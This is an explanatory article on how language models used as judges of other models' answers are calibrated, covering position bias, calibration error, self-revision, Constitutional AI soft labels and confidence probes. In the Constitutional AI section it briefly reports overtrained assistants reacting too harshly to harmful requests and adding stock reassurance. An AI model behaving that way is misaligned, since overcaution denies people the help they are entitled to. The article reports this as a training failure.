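# Self-calibration in language models used as judges

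## What it means for a judge model to calibrate itself

A language model that assesses the output of other language models is called a judge model, or judge. Given a question and two candidate answers, the judge writes a short comparison and names the better answer. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Much of its appeal is its low cost. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one preference at about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a frontier model.

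Judge models err somewhat differently from people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while model-generated data have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of labels, but bias doesn't, and a model trained on biased labels learns the bias. Self-calibration means trying to make a judge's labels more reliable by using signals from the judge itself, such as its confidence or how much its answers vary over several runs, so that nobody has to check every label by hand.

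### From a comparison to a preference label

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm white and a runny yolk. Response A is a single line recommending six minutes in boiling water, then cold water. Response B recommends eleven minutes and is four neat paragraphs long. A program places the question and both responses in a prompt template. Lambert reprints an influential template from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, among other things, disregard the order and length of the responses, explain the comparison, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie.

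The output has two parts, an analysis and a verdict. The analysis is the reasoning before the decision, which in this example might note that eleven minutes leaves no runny yolk. The verdict is the code at the end, in this case A. The program reads that code and records a preference label, which means that A beats B for this question. Some systems store a probability instead of just the choice, which preserves some information about how close the decision was.

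Telling a judge model to disregard the order of the responses does not always work. Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it stands in the prompt. The usual test is to run the comparison twice and swap the responses the second time. If the response shown first wins both times, the judge chose by position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this test on 21 judges from nine providers. When every pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge picks the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 percentage points away from an even split.

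Developers use the labels for evaluation and for training. In evaluation, a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In training, developers either fit a reward model to the labels and use it to supply the training signal for another model, or adjust the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. A judge can also serve as the reward model itself by writing an analysis and a verdict for each new pair, in which case it is called a generative reward model. Training on a model's labels instead of people's is called AI feedback, and leading developers use it. Anthropic's January 2026 post on the new constitution for its Claude models lists rankings of possible responses among the data Claude produces that can be used to train later versions. A stray wrong label in evaluation shifts a ranking slightly, but systematic errors in training labels shape the next model.

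### Who decides which label is right

Unlike a factual question, a choice between two poems about autumn has no correct answer to check against, only readers' preferences, which differ. Suppose 70 of 100 readers prefer the first poem. If the target is the majority's choice, a judge that picks the first poem is right, and its confidence should be close to 100%. If the target is the vote of one reader chosen at random, the same verdict is right 70% of the time, which is the best any judge could do, and its confidence should be 70%. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses the single-reader target, treating a judge's confidence as an estimate of the probability that a human evaluator prefers the first response. A calibration figure means little unless its author specifies which of these targets it uses.

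Human votes are also an imperfect reference because a judge can reach respectable agreement with them while using little of the responses' content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), predictors that used only the surface form of two responses reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

Four benchmarks, each a set of comparisons with reference labels, recur in work on self-calibration:

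- RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, and was the first common benchmark for reward models.
- RewardBench 2 is its harder successor.
- RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors and ignores differences of style.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which the better answer is objectively correct.

Strong judges now match almost all the labels in some of these benchmarks. In tests that Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the labels in JudgeBench and 95.6% in RewardBench, while Qwen 3 8B matched 64.5% and 82.9%. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges matched between 79% and 85% of the human votes. Norman and colleagues conclude that preference labels hide real differences among strong judges. This fits the example of the two poems, since even a perfect judge can't match every label when readers disagree.

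Raw agreement also overstates how well a judge matches people, because two raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus chance agreement. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 0.849 but a κ of only 0.511. Chance explains only part of this gap, although they attribute the gap to it. With their figure of one third for chance agreement, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a κ of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since their raw figure leaves out every comparison that people scored as a tie.

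### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the same judge repeats the same comparison. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that prove right. Reports on judges often substitute one of these measures for another, but none of them can replace either of the others.

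A judge that always picks the first response is perfectly consistent but worthless, and some real judges come close to this. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992, but also the worst position bias of the 21 judges and one of the lowest κ values on JudgeBench. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a milder case, in which two small judges scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores correlated less well with human ratings.

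A judge model's apparent consistency depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At zero, it picks the most likely word almost every time. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, traced between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeats to the chosen temperature. The judges' severity, meaning how harshly they scored on average, barely changed with temperature. More repeats made the scores more precise but did not correct this error.

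A judge can also be accurate without being consistent, and this is easier to fix. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. The first has a 0.8 probability of being right on any given pair, independently on each run. The second gives the same verdict on a pair every time, so it is always wrong on the same fifth of the pairs. A majority vote over three runs raises the first judge's accuracy to 89.6%, while the second's stays at 80% no matter how many runs are used.

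Calibration needs its own measure, and the common one is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts verdicts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, acc(b) is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applies this to pairwise verdicts, using ten bins of equal width. A verdict's confidence is the probability assigned to the response the judge prefers, so it is never below one half.

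Suppose a judge model gives 100 verdicts, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence. Of the first 60, 48 are right, which is 80%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Of the other 40, 26 are right, which is 65%, so the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the verdicts, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. On average, the judge's confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 percentage points.

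Replacing the judge's reported 95% with 80%, and its 70% with 65%, reduces the ECE on these verdicts to zero but leaves every verdict unchanged and accuracy at 74%. The user can then act on the confidences, for instance by keeping only the 60 labels that are 80% accurate and sending the other 40 to a person. Even a judge that flips a coin is perfectly calibrated if it reports 50% confidence. In panels of many judges, Li similarly found that keeping only the most accurate judges could improve raw accuracy, but that after calibration the full panel, including its weak members, gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks in the main comparisons.

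A low ECE can also hide a bias. A judge might report 80% confidence in every comparison, but be right 90% of the time when it picks the second response and 70% of the time when it picks the first. If it picks each equally often, the two errors cancel within the bin and the ECE is zero, even though the judge is biased towards the first response. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* treats position bias as miscalibration within a group of comparisons, and requires calibration in every such group at once.

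Calculating expected calibration error (ECE) requires a confidence score for each verdict. An evaluator may take this score from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, a number the judge states, or the model's internal activations, and these can differ. Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study because most providers of commercial models do not expose token probabilities.

### What self-calibration covers

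Self-calibration means adjusting a judge's verdicts, or its confidence in them, using signals from the judge itself. In the simplest form, a developer measures the judge's confidence in each verdict and withholds verdicts that fall below a threshold. In reflection, the judge makes another pass to re-examine its verdict or analysis. A judge can also compare two of its own analyses of the same pair of responses and keep the verdict from the sounder one. Pooling combines verdicts from repeated runs. A developer can also train the next version of the judge on labels that the current version has checked. The term is broader than calibration in the sense of expected calibration error (ECE), since a majority vote may correct verdicts without improving the confidence figures.

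A result in Li's paper shows the limit of relying on signals from the judge alone. A judge that is right 30% of the time gives exactly as much information as one that is right 70% of the time, if someone knows its accuracy and can therefore reverse its verdicts. But the two judges could repeat themselves equally often and report identical confidence, so their output alone would not distinguish them. Some self-calibration methods therefore use a small set of outside labels to fit the adjustment. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* presents one that takes the judge's original confidence and a numerical representation of the text, learns from human-labelled comparisons where that confidence is wrong, and produces a corrected confidence for each new comparison. In tests on five datasets, it reduced miscalibration within groups and improved the judge's predictions.

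Other methods use human labels to correct a judge's average score without changing its individual labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of correct responses it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect responses it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all responses, the corrected estimate of the true share is (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a model whose responses are correct half the time receives an average score of 0.6, which the formula corrects to (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample from its average score, and proves that prediction-powered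 inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Both corrections suit someone who wants a trustworthy win rate, but they don't help someone who wants to train on the labels, because they don't identify which labels are wrong.

### The arithmetic of a second look

Reflection can mend a wrong verdict and can also spoil a right one. Let a be the judge's accuracy before revision. The correction rate c is the share of wrong verdicts that the revision makes right, and the corruption rate m is the share of right verdicts that it makes wrong. After revision the right verdicts consist of those that survived, a(1 − m), and those that the revision repaired, (1 − a)c. Subtracting the original a leaves the change in accuracy:

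change = (1 − a)c − am

Take 100 verdicts with a = 0.8 and c = 0.3. Of the 20 wrong verdicts, revision repairs 6. If m is 0.05, it spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, and accuracy rises by two points. If m is 0.10, it spoils 8, and accuracy falls by two points. The break-even point is 6/80, or 0.075. In general a revision pays only while m stays below c(1 − a)/a, and that ceiling drops quickly as the judge improves:

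| Accuracy before revision | Break-even corruption rate when c = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) notes that the same revision behaviour can help a moderate performer and harm a strong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores 96.4% on JudgeBench. If a reflection step corrected 30% of the errors of a judge at that level, it would still lower overall accuracy if it also changed more than about one in ninety right verdicts to wrong ones.

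Measurements on ordinary question answering, where a model revises its own answers, support this. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on other tasks. Llama3-8B spoiled 8.3% of its right answers and repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones, but it started at 93.6% and had few errors to repair, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%. Its break-even corruption rate, the share of right answers it could spoil without losing accuracy, was 1.6%. The corruption rate also varies with the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that models spoiled at most 2.1% of correct answers on problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and up to 13.25% on two harder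 benchmarks. Judging the quality of prose is probably closer to the harder benchmarks, though these experiments did not test judges.

Prompting does not easily remove the trade-off between correction and corruption. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama3-8B to look for mistakes, the average correction rate over three tasks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the corruption rate also rose, from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt that stressed confidence cut corruption to 3.8% and correction to 14.6%. Further rounds do not remove the trade-off either. If the correction rate c and the corruption rate m stay constant, accuracy moves towards c/(c + m), a limit that follows from the derivation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). With c = 0.3 and m = 0.05, the limit is 86%. With m = 0.10, it is 75%, which is below the example judge's starting accuracy of 80%.

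Estimating the two rates requires a record of each verdict before and after revision. Reitich illustrates this with an older experiment in which GPT-4's score on 200 problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. The net loss was eight, but the model could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its original errors. Formatting can also distort the count. If the scoring program cannot parse a first answer, it marks that answer wrong, and a second pass that only fixes the format then counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these format fixes from changes in content.

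The same paper extends the formula to a model that revises only its low-confidence answers, which links revision to calibration. The earlier judge, with a = 0.8, c = 0.3 and m = 0.10, loses two points if it revises everything. If a confidence threshold selects 70% of its wrong verdicts and 20% of its right ones, and c and m stay the same among the selected verdicts, revision corrects 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2% of all verdicts and spoils 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 1.6%, a gain of 2.6 points. The gain depends on confidence being lower where the judge is wrong. A threshold that selected right and wrong verdicts at the same rate would only shrink the original loss.

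## Constitutional AI and its successors: preference labels as probabilities

A judge's confidence can be built into the preference label itself, as well as used to select which verdicts to revise, so that the reward model learns different things from a near-tie and a clear win. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in the experiment that introduced AI feedback, reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. People supplied only a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

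### A label from two token probabilities

The judge in this experiment receives a conversation, one principle and two candidate responses marked (A) and (B). One principle asks for the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and a program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option and divides it by the sum of the two. If (A) has a probability of 0.45 and (B) has 0.30, with the rest spread over other continuations, the soft label for A is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, whereas a hard label would be 1, recording only that A won.

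Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 harmlessness labels, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. They trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They reported the impression that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, but gave no numbers. They suspected that soft labels worked because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and a calibration plot on test comparisons they wrote themselves supports this.

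### How a label of 0.6 trains a reward model

A reward model gives each response a score. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B. The model's implied probability that A is better is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and for a label q the training loss is

loss = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(d))

Each training step moves d in proportion to q − σ(d), the label minus the model's current probability. A positive difference widens the gap in favour of A, and a negative one narrows it. The table compares the two labels at four stages.

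| Score gap d | Model's probability for A | Push with label 0.6 | Push with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.28 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.38 | +0.02 |

At the start of training, a hard label of 1 produces a gradient five times as large as a label of 0.6 does. More importantly, training with a label of 0.6 settles at a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores and corrects any overshoot, while training with a label of 1 keeps widening the gap indefinitely, though ever more slowly.

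Hard labels can still convey a judge's uncertainty across many comparisons. If a judge favours the same kind of response in 80 of 100 similar comparisons, a reward model that can't memorise individual pairs will give that kind of response a probability near 0.8 of being preferred. Soft labels provide a probability for each pair, so the reward model needs fewer examples to learn this, provided the probabilities are accurate.

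### Written reasoning and the 40–60 limit

Bai and colleagues also had the judge reason step by step before answering. This improved accuracy for larger models but made the soft labels uninformative, because the judge typically identified the better option in its reasoning, which pushed the probability of the final token close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a judge would write an analysis favouring A 60% of the time and one favouring B 40% of the time. Once it has written "so (A) is less harmful", it gives the token (A) a probability of perhaps 0.99. The uncertainty is now in which analysis the judge writes, and a single run doesn't show that. Averaging the token probabilities over many analyses would bring the label back to about 0.6, but would take many times as much computation.

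Anthropic clamped the preference probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly and 40% to 60% improved them further, so the main experiments used the narrower range. Without clamping, the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses. Overtrained assistants in the same project reacted too harshly to harmful requests or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

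Clamping makes labels less confident but does not calibrate them. A label of 0.99 becomes 0.6 and a label of 0.01 becomes 0.4, so almost every comparison gets one of two values, and obvious cases can't be distinguished from borderline ones. If such labels favor the correct response in 80% of similar pairs, their average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, well below the true 0.8. The reward model then learns a score gap of about 0.24, compared with 1.39 from unclamped labels. Smaller gaps reduce the reward the assistant can gain from extreme responses, which is probably why the limit helped.

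### Google's labelling experiments

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared AI labels directly with human ones, which Anthropic had not done. It covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general model not specially trained to judge.

In the first labelling step, the judge explained which of two summaries was better. In the second, a program pasted that explanation into a new prompt ending with "Preferred Summary=" and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". The program repeated both steps with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results. If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. Written reasoning pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1, and averaging partly offsets this because a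 judge that reverses itself when the order changes produces a label near one half.

Such reversals were common. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of the pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, chose the same position for 56%, nearly always the second.

When the instructions were brief, asking the judge for an explanation raised its agreement with people by a little over one percentage point on each task, for example from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries. With detailed instructions, agreement on summaries reached 78.0%. Lee and colleagues compare this with an estimate that human annotators agree with one another 73–77% of the time on that dataset. The comparison probably favors the judge, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator was highly confident.

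Lee and colleagues then tried to improve the labels by sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting probabilities, which in principle should correct the overconfidence of a single explanation. Agreement instead fell from 78.0% with one explanation at temperature 0 to 76.2% with sixteen at temperature 0.3, and dropped steadily to 72.8% at temperature 1.0. Using four explanations instead of sixteen changed the result by at most 0.4 points. They suggest that random sampling produces worse explanations than always taking the most likely word. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of averaging, because it has no run with a single explanation at the higher temperatures.

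This result does not always hold. Bai and colleagues had found that averaging five analyses gave a small gain on their own test questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that repeated votes by one judge helped, with diminishing returns.

Small differences in label quality seemed to affect the models trained on those labels. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers, one on labels with 76.1% agreement and one on labels with 78.0%. People preferred the second summariser's output 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. However, the preferred summariser's reward model was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. The experiment compared only two summarisers, so it doesn't explain this reversal.

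Google's method still depended on the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method at Tencent, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge reasoned before scoring, and its scores were averaged over both orders of the answers. Its labels matched human ones 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. Training on these labels made the model win more preference comparisons, but people found fewer of its answers satisfactory. Giving the judge the reference answers raised its accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. Softening the original labels could have limited the damage, but it would not have made the judge more accurate.

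### Asking the judge whether it stands by its verdict

Another early idea was to ask the judge directly how certain it was. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this "self-validation" with GPT-3.5-turbo on 2,553 pairs of responses, each shown in both orders. Agreement with human labels rose from 54.72% to 54.86%, or about seven more matches in 5,106 verdicts. They attribute this small gain to an overconfident judge that made little effort to re-evaluate. That fits the result, but because the survey reports only the net change, the judge may instead have changed many verdicts and introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

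In the same test, asking for an explanation along with the verdict lowered agreement to 52.47%, the opposite of Google's finding with PaLM 2. It also made the judge far more sensitive to the order of the responses, and the share of pairs given the same verdict in both orders fell from 69% to 49%. GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge even in 2024, and these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The survey also shows that judges often miss ties when they must name a single outcome, so they can't supply trustworthy labels of 0.5. GPT-4-turbo matched 68–69% of the human labels that named a winner, but only 30% of the 962 labels that recorded a tie. The best of the five models compared, o3-mini, recognised 42% of the ties.

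### Training a judge to predict the split

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed training judges to report the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response B. For the two autumn poems that divided readers 70 to 30, the ideal output is 0.7 if response B is the more popular poem. The judge writes this number as text, after an optional written analysis, so the method doesn't need access to token probabilities.

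They offer two ways of training, depending on the labels available. When many people have judged each pair, a developer can use supervised training. If seven of ten annotators prefer B, the judge learns to write 0.7. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true share who prefer B. If that share is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

When each pair has a single vote, there is no share to copy, and Li and colleagues turn to reinforcement learning. The judge states a probability p that B is better, and the program compares it with the one recorded vote y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A. The reward is

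reward = 1 − (p − y)²

This is the Brier reward, which gives a judge the highest average score for reporting its honest estimate. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer B. A judge that always reports 1 scores 1 when the vote goes to B and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.70. Reporting 0.5 always scores 0.75. Reporting 0.7 scores 0.91 when the vote goes to B and 0.51 otherwise, an average of 0.79, which is the highest possible. The judge can therefore learn the split from single votes spread over many similar pairs. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalises confident errors much more heavily, but it gave worse results on both models.

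They trained two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Supervised training and reinforcement learning each used 50,000 votes, the first with ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and the second with one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. For comparison, they also converted the untrained models' output into probabilities in several ways. In the table, squared error measures the distance from the share of votes for B, and lower is better in every column.

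| Method | Gemma squared error | Gemma ECE | Qwen squared error | Qwen ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Untrained, stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Untrained, share of ten verdicts | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.192 | 0.217 |
| Untrained, token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
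| Supervised training | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward had the lowest squared error on both models, 28% below the best untrained conversion on Gemma and 43% below it on Qwen. The remaining error is large. On Gemma, predictions were typically off by about 28 percentage points, partly because the target is a rough estimate based on only ten votes.

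The calibration results are less clear. Training improved Qwen's calibration a great deal, but the untrained Gemma model's stated confidence after reasoning was already about as well calibrated as the trained judge's. Temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales the token probabilities with a single fitted number, did slightly better than either.

This may be partly because Li and colleagues trained the judge to predict the share of votes but computed ECE against the majority verdict, leaving out ties. By that standard, a correct answer of 70% for the two poems would count as 30 points too low. Squared error is therefore the fairer test of what the judge was trained to do.

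Reinforcement learning also reduced position bias. Before this training, when Qwen stated its confidence, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 50% of pairs, compared with 90% afterward. The training data contained every pair in both orders with the label reversed, so Qwen was directly trained to give consistent verdicts.

Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are a better use of a budget than fewer pairs with ten. Their main comparison changes both the training method and the data, but a further run on Qwen helps separate their effects. Reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each did worse than on the 50,000 pairs with one vote each, so the variety of pairs seems to matter.

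### Whether disagreement is information

The case for predicting a split rests on the premise that annotators' disagreement reflects real differences, not just careless labelling. Li and colleagues draw on psychological research in which people reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they define the problem differently or weigh its parts differently. One annotator may consistently value safety where another consistently values helpfulness, and a majority label then leaves out the minority's view.

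Other researchers treat the same kind of pair as a source of errors. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used summary comparisons in which human annotators had rated their own confidence from 1 to 9. Labels from LLaMA-3.3-70B matched the human choice less often when the annotator was less confident. The researchers call these mismatches label noise, and train reward models on easy pairs first and hard pairs last. On the summary task with Gemma-1-2B, the resulting model beat its untrained version in 88% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, compared with 80% for a model trained with conventional AI feedback.

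Even a perfect judge fails to match many individual labels when annotators disagree, whether they differ in values or are guessing, so this doesn't refute the premise. An annotator's low confidence is also different from disagreement between annotators.

The definitions in *Judging with Confidence* make it possible to state the difference exactly. Let p(h) be the probability that a particular person h prefers B when asked, and let p be the average over everyone. The variance of a single vote then has two parts:

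p(1 − p) = variance of p(h) between people + average of p(h)(1 − p(h))

The variance in votes comes from stable disagreement between people and from each person's own inconsistency. For a 70–30 split, the total variance is 0.21. All of it is disagreement if 70 readers in 100 would always choose B and 30 would always choose A, and all of it is inconsistency if every reader would choose B seven times in ten. One vote per person can't distinguish these cases, and the Brier reward trains the judge to output 0.7 in both. The method can therefore predict votes well even if the premise is false, but the prediction represents a minority view only in the first case.

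The main experiment can't settle the matter because its votes came from a model. Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied all the votes used for training and for the table above, each time playing one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concision or an everyday user. Differences between these votes reflect the persona instructions and random sampling, so they are a doubtful substitute for differences between people. Even separate models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concludes that such correlated errors undermine panels of judges. The errors of personas played by a single model probably overlap at least as much.

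Li and colleagues ran two tests against human judgements. On PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. On F1, a score that here gives ties as much weight as wins, the two were almost level, at 0.622 and 0.618. In the other test, people had preferred one chatbot to another in 43% of comparisons, and the most accurate of the trained judges was off by 7 percentage points. Both tests suggest that the training carries over to human preferences, but because the first uses only the majority verdict and the second only an overall win rate, neither checks whether the judge can identify the pairs people disagree about.

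A judge may report 0.5 either because people are evenly split or because it can't tell which answer is better. Li and colleagues intend their number to express only the first kind of uncertainty, and note that capturing the second would require the judge to predict a range of possible splits. A developer would want to handle the two cases differently. A label of 0.5 is correct for two equally popular poems, but if a judge gives that label to two mathematical proofs, one of which is wrong, someone else should check them. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs twice would show how much of a human split is stable, but neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues did this.

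## Linear probes and their rivals: reading a judge's confidence

Li and colleagues trained judges that predict how readers' opinions will split. A developer deciding whether to keep a label usually needs the probability that this particular label is right instead. Researchers mostly estimate that probability in one of four ways.

The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to prompt it for a score, often from 0 to 100, along with its verdict. This score is its stated confidence. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the verdict token, and Anthropic's soft labels are based on it. Two methods described later also build on it. SCOPE withholds uncertain verdicts, and CAMEL uses the margin between the two verdict tokens to trigger a second look. Repeated agreement is the share of several runs that end in the majority verdict. A probe is a small separate model that uses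 the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, to predict whether the verdict is right.

| Source | Access needed | Runs per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The judge's text | 1 |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the verdict tokens | 1 |
| Repeated agreement | The judge's text | 5 or 10 in the studies below |
| Probe | Internal activations, and verdicts already marked right or wrong | 1 |

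The four measures can differ widely on one comparison. When comparing the two egg recipes, a judge might state 90% confidence, give its verdict token a probability of 0.99, and repeat the verdict in eight of ten runs, while a probe estimates a 0.7 probability that the verdict is right.

### How the probe learns

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes of this kind at Meta. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. The probe takes the list h from a middle layer at the last token, after the judge has written its reasoning. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

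confidence = w · h + b, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of (confidence − y)², where y is 1 if the verdict matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The Brier reward uses the same squared error, but here training changes only the probe, not the judge. The prompt also told the judge to state any doubts in its reasoning, so that the probe could detect signs of hedging.

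The small training set contained 4,000 examples from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of response pairs. Half came from questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science, coding and similar subjects, and half from human votes. Radharapu and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of eight open judges with between 8 and 109 billion parameters. Three were from J1, a family of models fine-tuned for judging. The researchers then tested the probes on the rest of PPE and on two benchmarks absent from the training data, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

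The next table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over six of the judges. It leaves out the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
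| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

On checkable PPE questions, the probe had the lowest error for all six judges, between 0.018 and 0.075. It also needs about a tenth of the computation of repeated agreement, because the judge runs once instead of ten times and the probe itself adds almost no computation. Ten runs worked best among the numbers tried, and using more tended to make the judges look more certain without making them more accurate. The probe has no such advantage over stated confidence, which also takes a single run.

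The probe worked well on Llama Scout, one of the two mixture-of-experts judges. On the other, GPT-OSS 20B, its ECE on checkable questions was 0.119, slightly worse than the 0.103 from ten runs.

### What a lower ECE buys

A probe should also rank right verdicts above wrong ones, because good calibration alone isn't enough to identify which verdicts to throw out. Even a judge that flips a coin can have an ECE of zero. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

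The probe's lead over stated confidence nearly disappears when measured by AUROC. Radharapu and colleagues report AUROC on JudgeBench for seven judges. The probe beat stated confidence for six of them, but by less than two percentage points for five of those six. For Llama 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance, even though its ECE was well below that of stated confidence. The probe therefore seems to have learned mostly how far to lower the judge's confidence overall. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that forecasts world events. A probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers equally well, with AUROC of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

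The comparison is also a little unfair, because the probe learned from 4,000 labels and its rivals had none. A developer could use the same labels to rescale the judge's stated confidence. Similar rescaling improved token probabilities in Li and colleagues' experiment, so much of the probe's advantage might be available without access to the model's internals.

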